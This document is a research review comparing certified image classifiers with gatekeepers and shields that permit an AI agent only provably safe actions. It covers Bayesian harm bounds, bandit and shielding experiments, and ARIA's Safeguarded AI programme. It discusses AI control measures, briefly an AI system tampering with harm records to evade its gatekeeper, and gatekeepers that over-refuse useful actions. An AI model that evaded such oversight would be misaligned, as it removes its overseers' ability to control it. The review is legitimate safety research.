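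In *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), seven of 15 interviewees doubted that real attackers had the motivation or ability to attack their models. Another interviewee described criminals who exploited gaps in AI systems to commit fraud, probably without knowing that researchers study such attacks. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) and found that organisations had more defences if they had been exposed to threats or expected to be targeted.

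The only direct evidence about accuracy comes from a small survey in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, in which Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) asked 12 professionals how security practices might affect a machine-learning project. About two thirds chose accuracy as the main thing at risk, and the rest were evenly divided between running time and overall performance. The question covered security practices in general, and respondents gave their expectations, not reasons for rejecting a product. Of the eight who had worked with neural networks, five thought the most likely attack was to corrupt the training data, and only two named altered inputs, the kind of attack that a robustness certificate covers.

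### How much of the poor uptake is due to lost accuracy?

We can't tell from the evidence how much lost accuracy has limited the use of certified classifiers. Lipschitz networks take little compute to run but lose a lot of accuracy on ImageNet. Smoothing certifies more images but has to run the classifier thousands of times on each one. Both protect only against small changes to the image. No certified image classifier has yet been accurate, efficient and relevant to a common attack, so there is no case in which accuracy was the only obstacle.

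Networks trained to resist attacks, but not certified, lose less accuracy than certified ones and need no extra computing time for each picture. Even so, Mangal and colleagues describe practitioners as willing to deploy vulnerable models. This suggests that demand for robustness is low, which agrees with the surveys from 2020 to 2022. Lost accuracy could also be a reason, because networks trained to resist attacks still mislabel more ordinary photographs than the best standard classifiers.

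The accuracy loss alone would probably have kept certified classifiers out of most products. Few companies would accept LipNeXt's 34-point loss on ImageNet to prevent an attack they don't expect. But many of those companies would probably have ignored a certified classifier even if it lost no accuracy, so the lack of deployments adds little to the benchmark results as evidence about guaranteed-safe AI. Microsoft's antivirus models are the one documented case in which a company faced frequent attacks and had a guarantee that covered them. Microsoft accepted lower detection rates only in models that run beside its ordinary ones.

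## What would the same loss look like for certified actions?

In guaranteed-safe AI, a gatekeeper allows an AI system to take only actions that come with a valid proof. This can lose value in two ways. The gatekeeper may refuse good actions because its bound on the harm is too loose, or developers may simplify the system to make its actions easier to prove acceptable. Certified classifiers have a version of both losses. With actions, though, the user loses more when a proof fails, and new evidence can lead the gatekeeper to allow an action it had refused.

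### From altered pictures to possible worlds

The parts of the two settings correspond as follows.

| Certified classifier | Certified actions |
|---|---|
| Perturbation set of altered pictures | Plausible set of world models |
| The label does not change | The probability of harm stays at or below a threshold |
| Clean accuracy | Value that the system achieves without a gatekeeper |
| Certified accuracy | Value that the system achieves through permitted actions |
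| Certified training | Simplifying the system so that its actions are easier to prove acceptable |

Value means whatever the system is for, such as parcels delivered or money saved.

The theory of robust Markov decision processes already addresses how to act well in the worst plausible world. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task by its states, the available actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. The robust version uses a set of possible transition probabilities instead of a single one. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) defines a policy's worth as its expected return under the worst member of the set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) interprets the choice of that member as the decision of an adversary, who corresponds to the attacker who picks the worst altered picture.

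Over-approximation is a problem here too. Researchers commonly assume that the adversary can choose separately for each state, which makes the worst member easier to find. But this assumption can add worlds that nobody considers possible. Suppose one step of a two-step plan relies on a worn part that fails 10% of the time, but nobody knows which step. The plan fails 10% of the time either way. A verifier that takes the worst case for each step separately has to assume a worn part at both, so it calculates a 19% failure rate. If the threshold is 15%, the gatekeeper rejects a plan that is acceptable in every plausible world. Interval bounds are too loose for the same reason when they combine values that can't occur together.

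Even a perfect verifier would refuse some acceptably safe actions, because it has to consider every plausible world model and at most one of them is true. If the true model gives an action a 1% chance of harm and another plausible model gives it 30%, a gatekeeper with a 5% threshold has to refuse it. A perfect verifier for a classifier doesn't have this problem, because an attacker could produce any picture in the perturbation set. It certifies every picture on which the network is robust.

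A missing certificate also matters more for actions than for images. A classifier usually still labels an image it can't certify, which is why a weak verifier doesn't lower clean accuracy. But a system that requires proof won't take an action it can't certify, so the user loses whatever that action would have achieved.

Refusing a harmful action is a gain, however, so a fair measure has to separate refusals of harmful actions from other refusals. *CIVeX* (Rovai, 2026) does this for a gatekeeper that checks AI agents' actions before they change databases and other software. The gatekeeper calculates a cautious low estimate of an action's benefit under each candidate causal model, and permits the action only if the lowest of these estimates reaches a threshold. When an agent proposed a change to speed up a database, for example, the estimated saving was 3.10 milliseconds and the cautious estimate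 was 2.85, so the gatekeeper permitted the change.

In Rovai's scoring, refusing a harmful action earns points equal to the harm avoided, and refusing a beneficial one loses points equal to 30% of the benefit missed. In the hardest test, an agent that refused everything scored 0.99, while one that always knew the true effect scored 2.76. Refusing everything therefore looks fairly good, although it achieves nothing. Rovai chose the 30% figure, and a higher one would penalize caution more.

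### Refusing actions or simplifying the system

The second loss happens before the gatekeeper sees any action. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest several ways to make verification easier, and some of them could make the system less useful:

- Developers could replace neural networks, or key parts of them, with conventional software that is easier to verify. The software may do the job less well.
- They could verify the system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it passes again. Proofs over short periods are easier, but the system might have to abandon a plan that takes months to pay off.
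- They could choose a safety rule that is stricter than necessary but easier to state, such as a rule that the system must have no incentive to influence the outside world. Such a rule could also exclude useful influence.

Another option is to simplify the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a more abstract model may be easier to verify against but less accurate. If the model must also be conservative, the lost detail leads to refusals. For example, a warehouse model that records only which zone each person is in has to allow for a person standing right beside the robot whenever they share a zone. The gatekeeper would then refuse many safe movements.

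Simplifying a system can still be worthwhile if it prevents enough refusals, as these invented figures show.

| System | Value without gatekeeper | Value with gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 40 |
| Simplified | 85 | 70 |

The original system loses 60 points to refusals. The simplified one loses 15 points to simplification and 15 to refusals, so it is the better choice for anyone who needs the gatekeeper. Certified training likewise gives up clean accuracy to gain certified accuracy.

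### A bound on the probability of harm

The number of refusals depends on the size of the plausible set. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) defines this set with probabilities and uses it to prove a bound on harm.

The method starts with a list of theories, each a world model that gives every action a probability of harm. Each theory has a prior probability, assigned before any data. Bayes' rule gives its posterior probability by multiplying the prior by the probability that the theory assigned to the data, then rescaling so that the posteriors of all the theories add up to 1. The theories can also differ about what counts as harm, so developers don't have to settle every ambiguity in advance.

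Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of wise people whose views all fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the members vote, the majority may overrule the one who correctly predicts harm. Relying on the committee's highest estimate of harm is safe because it can never be lower than the correct member's estimate.

In practice some theories fit the data far better than others, so the set includes only those that pass a test:

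posterior of the theory ≥ α × (posterior of the theory + posteriors of all likelier theories)

The developer chooses α, a number between 0 and 1. At α = 1 only the likeliest theory passes, and a smaller α lets in more. The bound is then

true probability of harm ≤ largest probability of harm given by any theory in the set.

With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds for every action at every moment, as long as α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory.

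The proof depends on the true theory's posterior rarely falling far, which holds because that theory generated the data. Bengio and colleagues show that 1 divided by this posterior never rises on average. Suppose it were a share price with more than a one-in-ten chance of ever reaching ten times its starting value. A buyer could wait to sell until then and make a profit on average, which is impossible if the price never rises on average. So the chance that the true theory's posterior ever falls below a tenth of its prior is at most one in ten.

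If α is below a tenth of the true theory's prior, the true theory passes the test with at least 90% probability, because the sum in brackets is never more than 1. When the true theory is in the set, the largest estimate of harm is at least as high as the true one.

The condition on α depends on the prior probability of the true theory, which nobody knows, so developers have to assume a minimum for it. If the true theory isn't on the list, its prior is zero and no value of α gives a guarantee.

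### A worked example

Suppose theories A and B each have a prior of 0.5. A gives an action a 0.01 probability of harm, and B gives it 0.30. The gatekeeper refuses any action whose bound is above 0.05. With δ = 0.1, α has to be below 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the developer chooses 0.04.

| | Posterior of A | Posterior of B | Average harm | Bound | Decision under the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No data | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.155 | 0.30 | refuse |
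| Some data | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.039 | 0.30 | refuse |
| More data | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.01 | permit |

In the second row, the average is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.039, so a gatekeeper that used the average would permit the action. But B's posterior of 0.10 is above 0.04, so B is in the plausible set and the bound is 0.30. In the third row, B's posterior has fallen to 0.02, so B leaves the set and the bound is A's estimate of 0.01.

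If A is true, refusing the action in the second row is a loss, because the action was acceptable. If B is true, permitting the action in the third row is a mistake, but the proof shows that B's posterior has at most a 10% chance of ever falling that low.

That 10% applies across all deployments, so more than one in ten permitted actions could be mistakes. Suppose the true theory drops out of the set in 10 of 100 deployments, and the gatekeeper permits the action in only 20 of them. All 10 failures could be among those 20. *When Should Semantic Priors Enter Partially-Identified Causal Discovery?* (2026), which uses a similar worst-case rule for choosing actions, makes the same distinction. Its bound limits the chance that the system both acts and does harm, but not the chance of harm among the actions it takes.

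### How evidence reduces the loss

The only difference between the second and third rows is more data. Each harmless trial of the action multiplies the odds in favour of A by 1.41, because a harmless result has a probability of 0.99 under A and 0.70 under B. Starting from the second row, three harmless trials bring B's posterior down to 0.038, and the gatekeeper permits the action.

A stronger guarantee needs more evidence, but the amount grows slowly. With δ = 0.01 and α = 0.004, it would take ten harmless trials instead of three. If there were a million equally likely theories and δ stayed at 0.1, α would have to be below one in ten million. Even then, about 47 harmless trials would be enough to exclude a theory like B that was initially as likely as A.

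Classifiers have no equivalent, because their developers fix the perturbation radius in advance. More training data can produce a better network, but the proof still has to cover the same perturbation set.

A gatekeeper that refuses an action also prevents anyone from learning what the action does, so the evidence has to come from somewhere else. Rovai's gatekeeper can give the verdict "experiment" when the existing data can't show an action's effect, provided the action uses few resources and is reversible. The agent then gathers evidence and asks again. Bengio and colleagues suggest a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour to the agent. Neither idea helps much with an irreversible action that nobody has ever taken.

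### Harmless actions that stay refused

More data helps only if the theories assign it different probabilities. If A and B give every observation the same probability, their posteriors stay at 0.5 each however much data arrives, so the bound stays at 0.30 and the gatekeeper never allows the action. Using the average instead doesn't help, because 0.155 is also above the threshold.

A water company might want to use a new coating in its pipes. Under one theory the coating is harmless, and under another it starts poisoning the water after twenty years. Nineteen years of clean samples would fit both theories equally well. Artificially aging the coating in a laboratory might show which theory is wrong, but ordinary use would not until the twenty years were over.

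Some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still treat harmless actions as harmful. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem, and nobody has shown how to limit the effect on the agent's usefulness. A theory with a low enough prior never enters the set, which gives some protection. But α has to be less than δ times the prior of the true theory, so with δ = 0.1, a pessimistic theory whose prior is just over a tenth of the true theory's can remain in the set if it fits the data equally well.

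Keeping such theories is sometimes useful. Bengio and colleagues describe two theories, one in which harm means that harm has occurred and another in which it means that someone has recorded harm. The two make identical predictions as long as the recording works, so with a small enough α both are likely to stay in the set. If the first theory counts tampering with the records as harmful, the gatekeeper can block the AI system's first attempt to tamper. But the gatekeeper cannot keep the first theory and drop the one about the pipes, because its rule depends only on how probable each theory is.

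### Cheaper and weaker rules

Because the plausible set is hard to compute, Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound that doesn't need it. This bound is the largest product of any theory's posterior and its probability of harm, divided by δ times the prior of the true theory. In the example, it is 0.03 / 0.05 = 0.6 in the second row and about 0.2 in the third. Even if the evidence ruled out B completely, the bound would be 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.2, so the gatekeeper would never permit the action. In other cases the bound can exceed 1, and then it guarantees nothing. Most of this loss comes from the method of proof, since the plausible-set bound permits the same action in the third row.

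A gatekeeper can also refuse fewer actions if its guarantee is weaker. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes one that predicts harm by averaging over theories. It withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by too much compared with staying silent. The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of harm and the probability of no harm. In the worked example, acting carries a 3.9% risk. If silence carried a 2% risk, acting would double the odds of harm and raise the log-odds by about 0.7. If silence carried a 5% risk, acting would be safer.

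This design assumes that staying silent is the cautious option. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues say that cases where silence is risky need separate analysis. An acting system would need a safe default, such as a backup controller. The guarantee is also weaker because it is relative to what the data make probable, not to the true world. In the second row, using the average would permit an action that causes harm 30% of the time if B is true.

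They also warn that individually acceptable releases can add up to a larger risk. To keep the total risk of a hundred independent actions at 5%, the threshold for each would have to be about 0.05%. At that threshold, the gatekeeper would refuse the action in the example even if everyone knew that A was true.

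## How much performance was lost when actions were certified against uncertain models?

In small simulated tasks, agents held to a certified limit on risk have sometimes earned nothing and sometimes earned more than agents without one. They did worst when they had to learn how the world works from the few actions they were allowed to take, and best when the researchers knew the true probabilities or could sample from them thousands of times. No larger demonstration seems to have measured the loss.

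### A bandit that explodes

Bengio and colleagues tested their bound on harm in a bandit problem, where an agent repeatedly picks one of ten options, called arms, and receives a random reward. The agent can see which of ten features each arm has, but not which features count toward the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that count, and individual rewards vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1.

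The bandit explodes and the episode ends if any single reward exceeds a threshold. This threshold is the average reward of the best arm in a typical episode, calculated to be about 4.1, so the best arms are also the most dangerous.

| Average reward of the arm | Chance of explosion per pull | Chance of explosion in 25 pulls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09% | 2% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 35% |
| 3 | 13% | 97% |
| 4 | 45% | almost 100% |

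Bengio and colleagues chose this design to imitate cases where something the user wants, such as profit, conflicts with safety. An episode lasts at most 25 pulls. The agent starts with no information about which of the 1,024 possible hidden lists is true, and learns from the rewards it gets. It tends to pick the arms with the highest expected reward.

A guardrail refuses any arm whose estimated chance of explosion is above a cutoff. If it refuses all ten arms, the episode ends. The experiment compared four guardrails:

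- One knows the hidden list.
- One averages the chance of explosion over all 1,024 lists, weighted by their posteriors.
- One uses the highest chance given by any list in the plausible set, whose size depends on α.
- One uses a simpler bound that is valid only if the observations are independent, which they are not here because the agent's choices depend on earlier rewards.

Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes for each setting. The guardrail that used the true model almost eliminated explosions at low cutoffs, but not at a cutoff of 10%. An agent that took a 10% risk 25 times would cause an explosion in 93% of episodes. The guardrail that averaged also prevented explosions at low cutoffs. At higher cutoffs it allowed many, and the agent generally earned less than with the guardrail that used the true model.

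With α near 1, the plausible-set guardrail rarely refused anything, and explosions were frequent. The agent earned more by taking these risks, up to the point where early explosions cut too many episodes short. With α near 0, the guardrail refused almost every arm, so there were few explosions and little reward. At intermediate values, the guardrail performed about as well as averaging, sometimes a little better or worse.

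### The guarantee held only where the agent was useless

The theorem behind the plausible-set guardrail requires α to be below δ, the allowed probability of failure, times the prior of the true theory. Each hidden list has a prior of 1/1,024, so a guarantee with δ = 0.1 needs α below about 0.0001. Once α reaches 0.001, the bound on the failure probability is 100% and the guarantee is vacuous. The agent stayed useful at middling values of α, which are far above 0.001.

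The first pull shows why a valid guarantee is so restrictive here. The agent has seen no rewards yet, so all 1,024 lists are equally likely, and with α below 0.0001 they are all in the plausible set. In one of them, every feature adds reward. The guardrail therefore has to assume that all of an arm's features add reward, and with a cutoff of 10% it can permit only arms with at most two features. Only about one arm in 18 qualifies. In 57% of episodes, none of the ten arms does, and the episode ends before the agent pulls an arm. A guardrail that knew the hidden list would permit about five of the ten arms on average.

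A few informative pulls would rule out most of the lists, but the guardrail blocks them. Pulling an arm with two features gives no information about the other eight features.

The settings without a valid guarantee were also less safe than their overall results suggested. Bengio and colleagues measured how often the plausible-set estimate was at least as high as the true chance of explosion. Overall, this happened far more often than the theorem promised for larger values of α, but the estimate was usually too low for arms with a 50% chance of explosion. The less dangerous arms, for which an underestimate matters less, raised the overall figure.

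This is one experiment with a deliberately awkward task and a prior that favours no theory. A better-informed prior would allow a larger α and fewer refusals.

### Shields that learn as they go

A larger body of work exists on shields, which block any action that makes an accident too likely while an agent learns by trial and error. Computing a shield usually requires the probability that each action leads from one situation, or state, to another. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where the agent knows which transitions are possible but has to learn their probabilities.

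The shield keeps a range for each probability and narrows it as data arrive. By default, it looks 100 steps ahead and allows an action if the agent could then stay safe with at least 95% probability in the worst case within those ranges. If no action passes, it allows the actions within one percentage point of the safest.

The clearest comparison comes from two simulated tasks. In Gravity, the agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well that may drag it in. Later checkpoints are riskier, each step carries a small penalty, and the agent can leave early. In Crossroads, it chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one on which it may have an accident. Each result is an average over 100 repetitions.

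| Task | Shield | Reward | Unsafe episodes | Basis of the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity | none | 30.35 | 99.2% | – |
| Gravity | known model | 19.86 | 4.5% | true probabilities |
| Gravity | learned, default | 8.27 | 3.9% | learned ranges, no statistical guarantee |
| Gravity | learned, with guarantee | −2.56 | 0.0% | ranges that all hold with 90% confidence |
| Crossroads | none | 9.57 | 40.1% | – |
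| Crossroads | learned, default | 5.12 | 0.0% | learned ranges, no statistical guarantee |

In Gravity, the total loss of 32.9 points has three similar parts: 10.5 from keeping to the safety limit with full knowledge of the probabilities, 11.6 from having to learn them, and 10.8 from requiring ranges with a statistical guarantee. The agent with the strongest guarantee earned less than one that left at once might have, because it lost points for its steps and collected little. Only the last two parts of the loss come from uncertainty. The first comes from avoiding crashes, and the baseline agent, which crashes in 99% of episodes, is hardly a fair standard.

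Whether a shield is worth using depends on how bad an accident is, and the rewards in the table leave out the penalty for unsafe episodes that the researchers used in training. In Gravity, the known-model shield lowers reward by 10.5 points per episode and prevents about 95 accidents per 100 episodes, so it is worth using if preventing an accident is worth more than about 11 points. The threshold is 23 points for the default learned shield and 33 for the one with a guarantee.

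A more accurate model would not remove the performance loss in Crossroads, because the rewarding road leads to an accident in 40% of episodes and even a shield with the true probabilities would have to block it.

### Longer guarantees and weaker ones

Brorholt and colleagues also varied how far ahead the default shield looks. These are the results for Gravity.

| Steps ahead | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
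|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 50 | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| 100 | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 1.24 | 1.5% |

Guaranteeing safety for longer periods eliminated most of the reward. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest verifying a system for a limited period, which would avoid much of this loss but may miss harm that occurs later. In Crossroads, shields that checked 75 or fewer steps ahead let the agent take the dangerous road, and 40.1% of episodes ended badly, the same percentage as with no shield.

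The learning process also weakens the guarantee. During training, the agent ignores the shield and takes a random action 5% of the time. Brorholt and colleagues allow this because a shield doesn't distinguish between actions known to be risky and actions about which too little is known. When they restricted the random actions to permitted ones, the agent stopped exploring once it had found one acceptable route, and in Gravity and one other task it never found the better ones.

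Worst-case caution did not always make the agent safer. In a task where an aircraft must avoid another plane, the default shield's final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, above the 5% limit. The shield assesses each state without counting the risk the agent has already taken, so the total can exceed the limit. It also favours familiar routes, because an imperfect route that the agent has flown many times has narrower uncertainty ranges and so looks safer than a better route it has rarely tried.

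Changing how often the researchers recomputed the shield could change the results substantially. In Gravity, the reward was −2.32 with updates every 250 episodes and 12.92 with updates every 2,000. In another task, frequent updates gave the higher reward. The overall pattern in these tables is therefore more reliable than the size of the loss in any one row.

### How much data a guarantee needs

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) sampled every action in every state in a simulator, between 10 and 20,000 times each, before building the shield. From the samples they computed ranges that contain all the true outcome probabilities with 95% confidence. They then built a shield that keeps the agent safe for every combination of probabilities in those ranges.

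Their shield avoids accumulating risk by keeping a budget. The budget starts at the accident probability the user accepts, say 5%. The shield allows an action only if the worst-case average of the budgets needed afterwards is no more than the current budget. Suppose an action leads with 40% probability to a place that needs a budget of 10%, and otherwise to one that needs 1%. The average is 4.6%, which is below 5%, so the shield allows the action.

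They proved that this shield permits every policy that is safe in the worst case, and no others. That removes the loss that certified classifiers suffer from loose bounds. The remaining loss comes from the safety limit and from the width of the ranges. (Their implementation simplifies how the budget is shared out, so it may refuse slightly more than the theorem requires.)

The width of the ranges is a serious problem when data are scarce. Suppose an environment has 5,000 possible transitions, and a possible accident never appears in the samples. With the interval that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use, the highest accident probability that the data allow is as follows:

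| Samples without an accident | Highest probability per step | Highest probability over 100 such steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 71% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 1.2% | 71% |
| 20,000 | 0.06% | 6% |

The experiments covered two versions each of three tasks: managing a buffer for media streaming, crossing a grid with bombs, and a small Pac-Man game. With few samples, the certified agents earned less than an agent whose shield used the true probabilities. In the version of Pac-Man where the player sometimes slips, the probability ranges were at first so wide that no shield could meet the safety limit, even though it only required the player to avoid the ghost half the time. As the samples increased, the certified agents' reward approached that of the agent whose shield used the true probabilities.

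For comparison, an uncertified shield used the best estimate of each probability and ignored the uncertainty. It often earned high rewards, but with small and moderate samples it frequently broke the safety limit. The certified shields met the limit in every test that could be run, but each evaluation used only 15 episodes. An agent that was safe in 95% of episodes would get through 15 without an accident almost half the time, so such a test can't confirm a 99% limit. Assurance that the certified shields meet the limit therefore has to come mostly from the proof.

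Hamel-De le Court and colleagues did not test an agent without a shield, so their results measure the loss from uncertainty but not the full loss from requiring safety. The data requirement is also large for such small tasks. The bomb grid has 225 cells and five actions, so taking 20,000 samples of each action in each cell requires 22.5 million samples. A simulator can supply them safely, but outside a simulator, somebody would have to take dangerous actions to measure their risk.

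### When a shield raises the reward

When the model is known, a shield can help an agent earn more reward. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used shields whose models were generated from the tasks themselves. In one task, agents had to cross slippery ground beside lava. Shielded agents reached high rewards early with few accidents, while the unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept having accidents throughout training. In another task, agents had to avoid a pursuer. The unshielded agent never learned to escape, and its reward stayed low. The shielded agent didn't have to learn to avoid the pursuer by trial and error, so its training could focus on the task.

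These results are averages over five training runs, and an unshielded agent might catch up with much more training. But they show that certifying actions does not have to reduce reward. No comparable result is on record for certified classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

Part of the loss elsewhere may come from what an agent does after its action is blocked. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) reports that existing shields commonly substitute a random safe action or hand control to a fixed backup. Both ignore how the replacement affects later rewards. The paper's shield simulates a few safe steps ahead and chooses the replacement that leads to the best outcome. In grid tasks, this improved performance and kept the same hard guarantee, and even a short simulation was sometimes enough to find the best path.

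*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect a small loss when the safety-relevant probabilities are known, because training with its shield yields a reward close to optimal. The agents in Gravity lost a further 11.6 to 22.4 points because they did not know those probabilities, so most of the evidence for a large loss reflects what the agent doesn't know rather than the checking itself.

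### How simple the tests are

The bandit has ten actions and 1,024 theories, few enough to check every one at every step. Brorholt and colleagues' tasks have between 202 and 2,000 states, and Hamel-De le Court and colleagues computed shields for models with up to 4,950 states. The perturbation set of a single CIFAR-10 image contains vastly more possible images.

A safety model can be much smaller than the task it covers. In the Pac-Man game, each of the 28 free cells may hold a coin, which allows up to 268 million coin arrangements for each position of the player and the ghost. The coins don't affect whether the ghost catches the player, so the shield's model leaves them out and has only 4,624 states. This works when a person can identify in advance what matters for safety, which is easy in Pac-Man.

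These experiments also don't test the hardest kind of uncertainty, in which the truth is missing from the possibilities considered at the start. The true hidden list in the bandit is always one of the 1,024 that the guardrail considers. Brorholt and colleagues tell the agent which transitions are possible, and Hamel-De le Court and colleagues supply either the same information or the smallest probability that any transition can have. The experiments define an accident exactly, as touching a bomb or meeting a ghost, so nobody has to decide what counts as harm.

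Small tasks let researchers compute exact worst cases and collect enough data, which should make the measured loss smaller than in a realistic setting. But the bandit ties reward to danger, and Gravity puts its best rewards beside the well. Many useful tasks don't have that conflict between reward and safety, and a gatekeeper might reduce performance much less on them.

### The promised demonstrations

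The largest attempt to test the idea outside such small tasks is Safeguarded AI, a programme of ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research. Its first director was David Dalrymple, who led the guaranteed-safe proposal. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024), the programme would use advanced AI to help people build a gatekeeper, and would end with a convincing proof of concept in at least one narrow domain. In one call for applications, ARIA suggested energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications as domains.

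ARIA has since changed its plan. It had set aside £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the machine-learning parts of the system, but it cancelled the selection. In an interview published in November (ARIA, 2025), the programme's leadership said it would probably have chosen no team, because it now expected frontier AI to develop many of the necessary capabilities anyway. In 2026, ARIA announced on its *Safeguarded AI* page that the programme would put more effort into its tools and shift the main focus of its applications towards cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* gives the pace of frontier AI as the first of two reasons for revising the original aim.

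No demonstration from ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme appears to have compared a certified system with an uncertified one on the same task. In August 2026, the programme's page still listed a gatekeeper that works where safety is critical as a condition of success, and the programme seems not to have demonstrated one yet. An energy network would be a good place to make the comparison, because its operators already know what it costs to run without a gatekeeper.

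Hatfield-Dodds has offered to bet on a different set of projects, the ideas in the post *Provably Safe AI* for showing what proofs can do. One is a lock that nobody can pick. He predicted that nobody would attempt the lock, or that its design or manufacture would fail, or that someone would pick it. He offered to bet up to $10,000 on this at odds of up to ten to one, and was also willing to bet against the other ideas with a physical component. A co-author of the guaranteed-safe proposal replied that he would like to accept, after thinking about the exact terms. In a later comment, Hatfield-Dodds called the proposal "vaporware" and wrote that he would love to see a demonstration project and perhaps lose the bet.

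The two sides were to settle the bet by the end of 2026 unless they agreed otherwise, and neither seems to have claimed victory. A successful lock would show that a proof can hold for a physical object, which Hatfield-Dodds doubts. It would provide little evidence about lost performance unless somebody also compared its cost and performance with those of an ordinary lock.

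## Which differences make certifying actions less costly?

A guaranteed-safe AI system should avoid the largest accuracy loss seen in certified image classifiers, because its gatekeeper checks the proposed action and the AI system itself does not have to be trained to be provable. An agent can also follow a safe backup plan when a proof fails, and it can often reach the same goal in several ways, whereas a picture has one correct label. But each advantage holds only for some kinds of work, and proponents keep the expected loss small partly by avoiding the hardest domains.

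### Proofs about actions, not networks

Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the guaranteed-safe proposal, agrees with critics of neural network verification that interval bounds and similar methods can handle small networks but are unlikely to be practical for the large ones behind current AI systems. In his scheme, the AI system can compute a solution by any method, but it has to supply a proof that the solution meets a written specification. Finding a proof may be hard, but checking one is simple and takes little computation, and the gatekeeper never has to look inside the network.

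Suppose an AI system proposes tomorrow's output for every power station in a region. A checker can calculate the flow on each power line and compare it with the line's limit. The calculation is the same whether an engineer or a network with two billion parameters produced the schedule.

Developers of classifiers could also leave a trained network unchanged and check each output. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) warns that doing this with most certification methods severely reduces performance or usefulness. The proof has to cover the network's behaviour over the whole perturbation set, which takes too long on large networks. Developers therefore retrained networks to make them easier to certify, and this caused more than half of the clean-accuracy loss on CIFAR-10. According to *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023), practitioners often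 prefer training on adversarial examples, partly because certified training causes more errors both with and without an attacker.

Omohundro's scheme removes the need for that retraining. The AI system keeps its full ability, and the user loses only what the gatekeeper refuses.

The advantage disappears if the proposed action is itself a neural network. An AI system might, for example, propose a new controller to run a factory robot for a month. If the controller is a neural network, the proof has to cover everything it might do in that month, so the developers would have to use a very small network or conventional software.

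Certified training constrains a network to make it easier to certify, and engineers can similarly constrain the software or plans that an AI system produces. Omohundro argues that nobody needs to verify arbitrary software, because engineers can design systems so that their safety is provable. How much performance this loses depends on the product. For DNA synthesis, Omohundro suggests that a biosafety board could list safe sequences and that machines should make only those. Checking a sequence against the list is trivial, but the machines would refuse every useful sequence that the board hasn't yet approved.

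### Staying recoverable

Nora Ammann, another co-author of the proposal, argues that it can be enough for a gatekeeper to prove that a simple backup controller could still bring an AI system to safety after its next action, without proving that the system's whole strategy is safe. Her example comes from *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021), which presents a design of this kind for machines such as robots and aircraft.

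The checker always stores a backup plan that it has already proved safe. Each step then works like this:

1. The main controller, which can be any AI system, proposes one command.
2. A second controller proposes a plan that begins with that command and ends somewhere safe, such as parked at the side of the road.
3. The checker tests the new plan against a model of the machine. If the plan is safe, the checker stores it and the machine carries out its first command.
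4. If the plan is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the machine carries out the next command in the old plan.

The machine therefore follows only plans proven safe, even if both controllers are faulty. This guarantee requires a safe plan at the start and an accurate model of the machine.

Black-box simplex could avoid a loss seen in Brorholt and colleagues' Gravity task, where the agent lost most of its reward when its shield had to look further ahead. Only the backup plan has to stay safe indefinitely, which is easy to prove for a parked car or a landed drone. The main controller can pursue a long, risky-looking strategy if a safe backup plan is still available.

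Mehmood and colleagues point out that safety alone is trivial to guarantee, since a checker could reject every new plan. They therefore also prove conditions under which the main controller keeps full control. Each of its commands must leave a safe plan available, the second controller must find a safe plan whenever one exists, and the checker must accept every safe plan. A checker that over-approximates can reject safe plans, which breaks the last condition.

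In one simulation, 12 robots crossed a circle to reach targets on the opposite side. The checker refused ten proposals, but every robot reached its target without a collision. In another simulation, F-16 aircraft had to pass through the same airspace. Neural networks designed to avoid collisions between two aircraft served as the second controller. The table gives the smallest distance between any two aircraft, in feet. The required separation was 1,500 feet.

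| Aircraft | Networks alone | With black-box simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 | 1,602 |
| 4 | 5,342 | 1,600 |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 |

With four aircraft, both systems were safe, but the networks alone forced much wider detours. The checker let the aircraft fly closer together and so stay nearer to their direct routes. In this case, adding a proof reduced the interference from safety measures. However, the simulation had no uncertainty, and a margin of half a foot would be worthless if the model were even slightly wrong. Mehmood and colleagues added sensor errors and disturbances to a check on seven robots, and the check still took only about two milliseconds. They did not measure how many more plans the checker would refuse.

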